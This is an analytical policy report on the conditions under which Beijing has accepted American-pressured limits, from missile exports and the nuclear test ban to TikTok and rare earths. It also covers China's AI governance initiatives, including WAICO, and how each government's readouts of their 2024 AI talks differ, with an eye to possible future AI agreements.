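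The leadership nevertheless pays attention to public opinion on foreign policy. According to Steinberg and Tan, Beijing asked the public in 2018 how it should respond to Trump's tariff threats, and later justified its retaliation by saying the Chinese public supported it. Beijing may have consulted people partly because it expected them to agree.

Other senior officials could remove or weaken Xi much more easily than the public could, but none of these experiments studied them. Li and Chen found that backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among party members and 11 points among everyone else. But only 161 party members read the version in which China stayed out, so the estimate for members is rough. Most of the party's roughly 100 million members also have no more say over Xi's position than other citizens do. Public anger over a concession would probably be most dangerous to Xi if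 senior rivals were already looking for a reason to move against him.

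## Technology limits that Beijing accepted under American pressure

In 1987 China was selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, which fired them at tankers in the Persian Gulf. The United States stopped relaxing its controls on high-technology exports to China and demanded an end to the sales. China's foreign minister, Wu Xueqian, denied the sales even after an American official showed him satellite photographs of a ship loading the missiles in China and unloading them in Iran. In March 1988 he gave way, telling an audience in Washington that China had taken "strict measures" to keep such missiles from reaching Iran. He linked the measures to a 1987 United Nations resolution, and the United States lifted its sanctions. In his doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which draws on interviews with officials from both countries, Medeiros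 observed that citing the UN "gave the appearance of not yielding to US pressure".

Beijing has accepted limits that Washington wanted on missile exports, nuclear tests, hacking, TikTok and rare earths. American pressure was rarely the only reason, and some of the promises did not last.

### Missile exports, 1991 to 2000

Washington wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement that the United States and six allies announced in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Chinese officials objected that China had no part in writing the rules. They also thought it unfair that the rules covered missiles, a successful Chinese export, but not the strike aircraft that America sold well.

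By 1991 China had preliminary contracts to sell M-9 missiles to Syria and the shorter-range M-11 to Pakistan. President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions that June, blocking sales of fast computers and halting new licences for satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets. In November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing, the first public visit by a senior American official since the killings around Tiananmen Square. The Americans expected Premier Li Peng to announce a commitment to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Li refused, and Baker was preparing to leave when he reached a deal with Foreign Minister Qian Qichen.

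The two governments described China's commitment to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) differently. Baker said China "intended to adhere" to it, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said China "may consider observing" it. Qian had refused to say that China "will observe" the rules, and Baker later wrote that the weaker wording left room for somebody in China's defence industry to cheat. Bush had to ask Li in person for a written commitment, which arrived in February 1992 as a classified letter. Beijing publicly confirmed Baker's version only after Washington lifted the sanctions.

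Chinese media said little about any of this. Medeiros found that *Aerospace Daily*, the newspaper of China's missile industry, did not even discuss the American sanctions on Chinese aerospace companies.

Beijing cancelled the sale to Syria. But in September 1992 Bush, who was behind in his re-election campaign, agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Chinese leaders considered this a violation of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. That November China shipped 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to the later testimony of a former CIA official. Beijing denied it. Chinese officials could also argue that the M-11's advertised range of 290 kilometres was just below the limit. The Americans replied that it would fly further with a lighter load.

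Three more rounds followed:

- October 1994. The United States had imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and Beijing refused for months to discuss them. It became willing to settle after President Bill Clinton stopped tying China's trade status to human rights. China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of the MTCR range and payload, which covered the M-11 whatever its advertised range. Washington lifted the sanctions.
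- 1997 and 1998. Qian privately promised to stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, after China had delivered about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered. The MTCR did not cover these missiles. In June 1998 China also promised not to help India or Pakistan build missiles for nuclear weapons. In return, President Jiang Zemin got two summits with Clinton, who said publicly in China that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.
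- November 2000. China extended its promise on nuclear-capable missiles to all countries and undertook to publish export control laws. The American announcement, which the Acronym Institute reproduced, waived sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran and resumed some commercial space business.

The promises had some effect. After 1994 China seems to have stopped exporting complete missiles of the kind the MTCR restricts. Its companies sold components and production equipment instead, and in 1995 Chinese officials said for the first time that their earlier commitment had never covered the MTCR's list of controlled parts. Gary Samore, who worked on the issue in Clinton's White House, said that Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in late 1998, months after promising to stop.

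When Washington announced the 2000 deal, Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, complained that China was selling "virtually the same promise" it had made in 1994 and then broken, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*. Beijing did not publish the missile export rules until August 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that by that September the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese organisations five times over transfers to Pakistan and Iran.

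American officials contributed to the disappointment by overselling each promise to Congress. Baker called the 1991 commitment "very, very substantial" and told legislators it specifically covered the M-11. Years later he acknowledged that he and Qian had not agreed on that.

### Two nuclear treaties

In June 1991 an American envoy offered to spare China the missile sanctions if it committed to the MTCR. Chinese leaders refused, but during the same visit they said they were considering joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Beijing had once denounced as a fraud. That August, Li Peng announced the decision to join to Japan's visiting prime minister, so it did not look like a concession to an American. China joined in March 1992.

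China was under several kinds of pressure to join the treaty. France had announced in June that it would join, which would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Foreign governments had also discovered the reactor that China had secretly agreed in 1983 to supply to Algeria, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2001). After Tiananmen, China also badly needed to improve its reputation.

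The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let China keep its nuclear weapons, so joining it required little military sacrifice. China had to require international inspection of the nuclear materials and equipment it sold to countries without the bomb, but it did not always do so. In 1996 Washington learned that a Chinese state company had sold magnets for enriching uranium to a Pakistani laboratory that was closed to inspectors. Washington threatened sanctions but decided against them after Beijing promised in a Foreign Ministry statement that May not to help uninspected nuclear plants. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under inspection, a much better record than on missiles.

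The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty required China to give up more, because it would make the American lead in testing experience permanent. By the summer of 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, and the United States more than 1,000. Beijing kept testing while it negotiated, and announced that it would stop on 29 July 1996, the day of its last test. It signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

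China helped write the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bound the United States. Chinese diplomats gave up their demand for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, but they made inspections harder to order. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

Observers disagreed at the time about why China signed. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account, says that Beijing suspended testing partly to persuade others that it would sign on schedule and partly to show that it was adapting to a world trend towards cooperation. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, lists international pressure and Japan's partial suspension of aid among the explanations offered at the time. The article suggests that China had made, or was about to make, a technical breakthrough that let it do without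 tests. The timing of the final tests is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

China's decision to stop nuclear testing in 1996 is the closest precedent for a capability limit on AI, and it weakens the argument that Beijing will never accept a freeze while it is behind. But a government that has tested a reliable warhead already has most of what it needs for deterrence, and Chinese leaders may not believe that any present level of AI is similarly sufficient.

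The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is still not in force. *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry Into Force* (Kimball, 2018) listed China and the United States among the eight countries whose failure to ratify the treaty was preventing this. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* suggests that Beijing may be waiting for Washington to ratify first. In February 2026, American officials accused China of secret nuclear testing, which China denied. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* (2026) argues that governments making such accusations should publish evidence and accept independent scrutiny.

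### Commercial hacking

American companies had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole their designs and passed them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for such hacking, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In August 2015, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from the thefts. Xi sent the party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks.

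On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. Washington did not impose the sanctions during the visit or in the months after it.

The wording made the promise easier for Xi to defend. It applied equally to both countries, although the Americans said they already did not steal for their companies. It did not cover ordinary espionage or require China to admit to hacking, and Xi had said before the trip that China was itself a victim of hacking. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed the same rule, which made it look less like a bilateral concession.

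Chinese hacking of American companies did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China had dropped sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed.

In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior National Security Agency official said that China was breaking the agreement. The Justice Department indicted two more Chinese hackers the next month. Beijing denied the charges. On a generous reading, the agreement restrained commercial theft for two or three years.

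### TikTok's algorithm

The dispute over TikTok lasted more than five years, and for most of that time Beijing refused to accept a sale of the app's American business. President Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell that business in August 2020. Later that month China's Commerce and Science ministries added personalised recommendation technology, such as TikTok's algorithm, to their list of restricted exports. ByteDance could then no longer sell the algorithm abroad without a Chinese licence.

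Beijing used this power several times. In March 2023 the Commerce Ministry said it would firmly oppose a forced sale of TikTok. An American law passed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. After Trump returned to office, he repeatedly postponed enforcement. An agreement was close in April 2025, but Beijing withheld its approval after Trump announced large new tariffs.

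The two governments reached a framework during trade talks in Madrid that September. A Chinese internet regulator said ByteDance would license the algorithm and entrust American users' data to a partner. The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, other investors took smaller shares, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance also kept TikTok's advertising and shopping businesses in the United States. The venture agreed to retrain the algorithm on American data.

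Washington got majority American ownership of TikTok's American business, roughly what Congress had demanded. But Beijing could say that a Chinese company had licensed its technology abroad and that Chinese officials had approved the deal under Chinese law, as a 2020 export rule required. Without that rule, ByteDance would simply have obeyed an American order, as ZTE did in 2018. A Chinese rule on testing dangerous AI models could let Beijing present a safety commitment in the same way.

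### Rare earths after Busan

On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, China announced a large expansion of its controls on rare earths. According to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025), the measures covered five more of these metals, along with ores and refining equipment. They also copied the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export goods from a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value.

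Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint* (2025) reported that Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China then suspended its October export controls for a year, and Washington suspended its ownership rule for the same period, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). The United States also cut some tariffs. China kept its April 2025 controls on seven rare earths.

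Beijing announced its suspension of export controls as an administrative decision. The Commerce Ministry gave no reason, and a Xinhua notice for Turkish readers, *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı* (2025), listed the six suspended announcements without mentioning Washington or Busan. In November 2026, China extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, and the ministry again issued only a short statement, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade institute described the parallel extension for gallium and other minerals as "continued goodwill and flexibility".

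Beijing has kept this promise so far, but it is doubtful that it conceded anything. It gave up controls it had announced three weeks before the summit, and in return Washington suspended a rule that was only slightly older. The Straits Times wrote that China's mineral controls had helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

The bargain was easy to sign and remains fragile because each government could restart its controls at short notice. VOA reported that on 25 November 2026 Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and that China's Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

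### Pressure, image, learning or interest

Medeiros gives American pressure much of the credit for China's arms control commitments between 1980 and 2001, but found that it worked only when Chinese leaders had a reason to want better relations. In 1991 Deng Xiaoping was fighting conservatives who wanted to prepare for confrontation with the West, and a successful meeting with Baker helped him show that engagement brought results. The sanctions gave Baker something to trade, but they would probably have achieved much less if Deng's opponents had been in charge.

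Medeiros also stresses learning. In the early 1980s China had only a few arms control specialists, mostly diplomats and soldiers. Over the next two decades weapons scientists and academics joined them, and many met American counterparts regularly. These specialists helped Beijing understand and carry out what it had signed, but they did not always favour concessions. China's arms control diplomats opposed the 1998 promise on missiles for South Asia, and Jiang overruled them. American scientists who criticised missile defence also taught Chinese colleagues arguments that Beijing later used against Washington.

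*Social States* (Johnston 2007) puts more weight on the social side of diplomacy. Alastair Iain Johnston argues that Chinese officials accepted more limits on China because they were increasingly involved in international security institutions. Some came to share the outlook of the diplomats they worked with, while others cared what those diplomats thought of China. Washington offered Beijing no large payment for signing the test ban, and in Johnston's account Beijing signed largely because it did not want to be the country that wrecked a treaty most of the world supported.

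That explanation suits the nuclear treaties better than the missile promises. Most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or wanted an end to testing, so refusing would have isolated China among developing countries whose good opinion it valued. Few of those countries cared about the MTCR, and China lost little standing by evading it. The simplest explanation for the rare earth suspension is self-interest, since each government suspended a new measure in exchange for the other doing the same.

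The theories are hard to separate because the same event often supports all of them. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty improved China's image, pleased Washington and required China to give up almost nothing. The test ban is more informative because it required a real military sacrifice and brought no relief from American sanctions. Concern about China's reputation must therefore have mattered a good deal, unless Chinese scientists really had finished their work.

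### Requests that Beijing refused

A list of limits that Beijing accepted makes it look more flexible than it is. Some refusals came from the same negotiations.

In July 1993 the CIA believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Washington demanded that the ship turn back, and American warships and aircraft followed it. Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador that the chemicals were not on board. Beijing refused to let Americans board the ship at sea, citing sovereignty. After about three weeks the two sides agreed to have a joint American, Chinese and Saudi team inspect it in a Saudi port. The team found no such chemicals. The United States neither apologised nor paid compensation.

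Chinese state television broadcast the final inspection, and in 2000 it was still replaying a programme that presented the affair as a diplomatic triumph. Medeiros reports that some Chinese officials had privately been willing to believe the American intelligence over their own government's investigation, and that they lost their trust in American intelligence as a result. An American demand to inspect a Chinese data centre on the basis of secret intelligence would revive memories of the affair, particularly if the intelligence proved wrong again.

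Beijing has also rejected generous American offers. In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support China's membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime and allow more American satellites on Chinese rockets in exchange for strict controls on missile technology. Medeiros believes Beijing refused because missile exports had by then become a dispute about Taiwan, which satellite business could not settle. That year Washington also offered not to sell Taiwan the most advanced missile defences if China ended its missile cooperation with Iran. The talks failed after Beijing demanded an end to all American cooperation with Taiwan on missile defence.

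Beijing has refused limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal more consistently than any other limit. When the first Trump administration asked China to join arms reduction talks with Russia, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. He knew the United States would not do this, since it had more than ten times as many warheads. His answer closely resembles the Chinese objection to a freeze on compute.

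### Conditions that recur

The table compares the cases in which Beijing accepted a limit.

| Limit | Did it bind Washington too? | Form | What Beijing got | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports, 1991–2000 | Washington already followed the MTCR | Letters, private promises and joint statements | Sanctions lifted or waived; assurances on Taiwan | Partly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Yes, as a fellow nuclear power | Multilateral treaty | Better standing; recognised nuclear status | Mostly, after early breaches |
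| Test ban, 1996 | Yes | Multilateral treaty and a Chinese moratorium | Better standing | No publicly proven breach; not ratified |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes | Leaders' announcement, then the G20 | No sanctions | For two or three years at most |
| TikTok, 2020–26 | No | Sale under Chinese export rules | ByteDance kept a stake and its algorithm | Sale completed |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Washington suspended a different rule | Matching suspensions | Relief from the ownership rule and tariffs | So far |

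Beijing often gained relief from actual or threatened American penalties when it accepted limits, but it accepted the nuclear treaties without such relief and the TikTok sale without reciprocity. Silence at home was less consistent. Official media said little about the missile promises or the rare earth suspension, but Xi made his promise on hacking beside Obama in front of reporters, and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons came out of a publicised meeting of presidents.

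In almost every case Beijing could describe the decision as its own, because it had joined a treaty or a Chinese ministry had issued a notice. This condition is easy to meet, since a government with firm control of its media can usually find such a description. Jiang's promise on cruise missiles for Iran is a partial exception. It was private, so the public did not need to hear of it, but the armed forces and the defence industry regarded it as capitulation. Jiang made it anyway, so even they could not always prevent a concession that the top leader wanted.

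None of these bargains gave American officials authority inside China, but Beijing does accept some foreign inspectors. In January 1993 it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of several steps that the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* lists as responses to foreign concern. Inspectors from the organisation that runs the convention have since visited Chinese chemical plants and other sites hundreds of times. China belongs to that organisation, which inspects American plants under the same rules. China's objection to inspections therefore seems to depend heavily on who sends the inspectors, although a chemical plant probably contains fewer secrets that matter to the balance of power than a leading AI laboratory.

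Beijing has kept multilateral commitments better than bilateral ones, which it tends to make depend on its overall relationship with Washington. After the United States agreed to sell F-16s to Taiwan in 1992, China sent missiles to Pakistan, and after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control. China might likewise abandon a promise on AI made in return for easier access to chips if Washington tightened its export controls again.

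## Why Beijing prefers writing AI governance initiatives to joining them

China cited the UN when it made its 1988 promise on missiles, which made the promise look less like a concession to Washington. A text that Beijing had written itself would disguise a concession even better. Since 2023 Beijing has written several texts on AI and persuaded dozens of countries to join a new AI organisation in Shanghai. But it has also signed more foreign AI texts than its reputation suggests, including one the Americans wrote.

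### What the Chinese texts ask for

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip rules and two weeks before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Some of the initiative was plainly about American policy, though it can hardly have been written in reply to the new rules. Beijing opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) reported. It also condemned technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, its usual terms for American restrictions.

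The rest of the initiative was milder. Beijing wanted AI to stay under human control, and it proposed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI and a testing system based on levels of risk, according to *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. It also wanted countries that supply AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that use them. The initiative consists of recommendations and binds nobody, including China.

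Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) noted that this came a few days after the White House published its own AI plan. The organisers of the annual conference had fixed its date beforehand, so the timing may not have been an attempt to upstage Washington, though it looks like one. Much of the plan is about data, infrastructure and industrial uses of AI. Its section on safety recommends risk assessment, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing information about AI threats.

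That last recommendation could help a Chinese official defend the incident channel with Washington, because he could say that China had proposed something similar a year earlier. Neither text would help him defend foreign inspectors or a ceiling on compute, and his critics could cite the clause about obstructing other countries against him.

Beijing's firmest promises have been about training. In September 2024 it promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2026 China's planning agency and other departments published another plan for international cooperation, with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

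### The organisation in Shanghai

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan were among them. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, the business news outlet Yicai reported.

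Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. A council of member states makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council must try to reach consensus, but if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough if only 26 members attended and voted. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, so in principle the other members could outvote Beijing.

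Members must pay annual contributions and give a year's notice before leaving. The council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules on AI, but Beijing has not advertised it that way. Xinhua said in July that joining would not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

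The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk, a Russian business site, reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO legally existed by the beginning of December.

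WAICO has done little so far except hold meetings. China's planning agency and the Foreign Ministry convened the first one for signatories on 17 July, the day after the ceremony, to discuss governance, industrial cooperation and how to set up the organisation (Sina's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026)). Iranian officials described a November meeting in Beijing as WAICO's first summit. They proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, so the organisation apparently did not have one.

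### Foreign texts that Beijing joined or declined

The table lists the main international AI texts since 2023 that China could have signed or supported. None is legally binding.

| Text | Written or hosted by | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Declined | Author |
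| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Joined | Joined |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Co-sponsored | Author |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI safety, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Declined | Joined |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Author | Co-sponsored |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea and the Netherlands | Declined | Joined |
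| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | France | Joined | Declined |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | Joined | Joined |

Beijing accepted five of the nine texts that others wrote. It accepted four of the five civilian texts but only one of the four on military AI.

China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is the most surprising, because the declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's vice minister of science and technology attended the summit, and China signed along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and cooperate on policy, but left each country to choose its own rules. Six months later in Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to work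 out the level at which an advanced model's risks become severe. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

The Paris and New Delhi texts contained much less about catastrophic risk. In Paris, about 60 countries endorsed a statement on making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. China therefore looked more cooperative than Washington without accepting any restriction. The New Delhi declaration, which more than 80 countries endorsed, was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

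### Two UN resolutions

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, reportedly including China. On 1 July the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, also without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, reportedly including the United States.

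Both texts cover only civilian AI, connect it with the UN's development goals, and call on rich countries to help poorer ones gain access to it. The Americans put more emphasis on safeguards, such as testing systems before and after release, and asked governments to stop using any AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese focused more on access and called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made clear at the time that he did not think American technology restrictions fitted that description.

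Beijing co-sponsored the first resolution, an American proposal on AI, five months after Washington had tightened the chip controls, so it does not refuse on principle to endorse such proposals. If it had objected to the mentions of safety or human rights, it would at least have let the resolution pass without co-sponsoring it.

Beijing could agree easily because Washington had threatened nobody over the resolution, American diplomats had negotiated the wording with other countries for months, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. Nobody could present its support as a surrender, and that support may have helped secure American backing for the Chinese resolution in July. Co-sponsoring also committed Beijing to almost nothing, since a General Assembly resolution of this kind cannot compel a government to test or stop anything. The two resolutions therefore show that Beijing can endorse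 American wording on AI safety, but not that it would do so if the wording required a sacrifice.

### Status, content or sovereignty

Some of Beijing's behaviour suggests that it cares about status and wants to be seen making the rules. In February 2023 it joined the Call to Action at the summit in The Hague, where the United States also announced its Political Declaration. More than 50 countries later endorsed the Declaration, but China did not. Both texts were voluntary and promoted responsible military use of AI. The obvious difference is that the Call to Action came from the summit's Dutch and South Korean hosts, while the State Department wrote the Declaration and then asked other governments to sign up.

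However, the American text was also more specific, and Beijing may have disliked the details. It asked governments to have senior officials oversee important military uses of AI, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any that behaved unexpectedly. Status also poorly explains why China signed in New Delhi, because India competes with China for leadership of developing countries.

The content of the texts explains more of the refusals. Beijing accepted general statements and tended to decline those that led towards standards for its developers or its armed forces. China has been just as careful in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support there for banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restricting the others. Beijing also proposed separating unacceptable weapons from acceptable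 ones in a 2022 paper, but a weapon would be unacceptable only if it could not be stopped once launched and could learn beyond what its makers expected. Few planned weapons would meet both conditions.

The content of an initiative doesn't fully explain whether Beijing joins it. The Blueprint that Beijing declined in Seoul in September 2024 included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden on much the same principle. Beijing may have declined the Blueprint because of something else in it, since it covered much more than nuclear weapons. Still, the episode fits poorly with the view that Beijing mainly wants to avoid appearing to yield to Washington, because Xi agreed to the principle with an American president after his diplomats had declined a document from South Korea and the Netherlands that included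 it. A joint statement by the two presidents presents China as America's equal, whereas signing the Blueprint would have made it one of about 60 signatories to a document written by others.

Chinese officials most readily cite sovereignty as their reason, but it explains little about the refusals, because all of these texts are voluntary and none would let foreigners into a Chinese laboratory. Sovereignty better explains what Beijing writes. The sovereignty clause of the 2023 initiative reappears in later Chinese proposals and in the statements of groups to which China belongs. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes Russia and India, has called for an AI dialogue based on respect for national sovereignty and for "a balance between development and security", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

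The main practical advantage of writing AI governance initiatives may be that they give Beijing grounds to refuse American requests. If Washington asked to inspect Chinese data centres, Beijing could quote language that dozens of governments have already accepted. Its refusal would then look like loyalty to a shared principle rather than stubbornness or a sign that China had something to hide.

### Diplomacy or representation?

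Critics think the initiatives have more to do with winning over developing countries than with making AI safe. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Bratislava, wrote that WAICO seemed to be mostly an "institutionalized container" for things China was already doing with individual countries. In the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she suggested that WAICO would help Beijing more by gathering supporters for its positions at the UN and creating openings for Chinese AI products than by writing principles.

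WAICO's published plans support her argument. The three priorities Xinhua listed in July were capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. Safety testing was not among them, although it would be an obvious task for an organisation whose members will probably use many Chinese models. Blablová pointed out that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could do real good by encouraging better testing.

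Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that Beijing was using WAICO to make state control of information look like a normal way to govern AI. He said members would get used to Chinese practices through training and technical standards, and could then promote them in more influential organisations. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, likewise warned Western readers against dismissing WAICO as theatre just because no G7 or EU country had joined.

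Chinese officials present the initiatives' focus on developing countries as what global governance has lacked. In October 2026 Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that the system could not become fairer until developing countries had more capacity, and that every country had the right to develop AI in its own way (Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*). An opinion piece on CGTN (2025) argued that any credible system had to deal with three economies producing more than three-quarters of AI patents, though it did not dwell on China being one of the three.

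The complaint about representation is fair, because AI accidents could affect people anywhere but only 28 countries signed at Bletchley, few of them from Africa. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But representation does not explain why the organisation has so little to do with safety, since poorer countries also need to know whether the models they import are dangerous.

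WAICO is not very representative yet. Its first 37 signatories, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, do not include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico or the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models.

Shortly before Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China would welcome American membership of Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The offer was easy to make because Washington was very unlikely to accept it. Few American presidents would want to defend to Congress a decision to join an organisation that China had designed, with headquarters in Shanghai, and whose founder had used the opening conference to criticise countries for "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has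 also been promoting its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to keep the supply chains for chips and AI secure from China.

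## How American and Chinese accounts of the same AI meetings differ

When Chinese and American officials meet, each government publishes its own account of the meeting, called a readout, without needing the other's approval. If Chinese leaders worry about appearing to yield, they might leave out what Washington asked for or present it as China's idea. But American officials, who want to impress voters, also leave things out, so a difference between the two readouts is not enough to establish what Beijing feared.

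### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to them near San Francisco the previous November. The officials issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

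They also disagreed about who should make the rules. Beijing wanted the United Nations to play the central role. Washington did not endorse this and spoke more loosely of building a global consensus.

Some of the difference probably came from who attended. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry and the internet regulator. Its diplomats are responsible for the whole relationship with Washington, so they would naturally write about that relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety and critical technology. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as with earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

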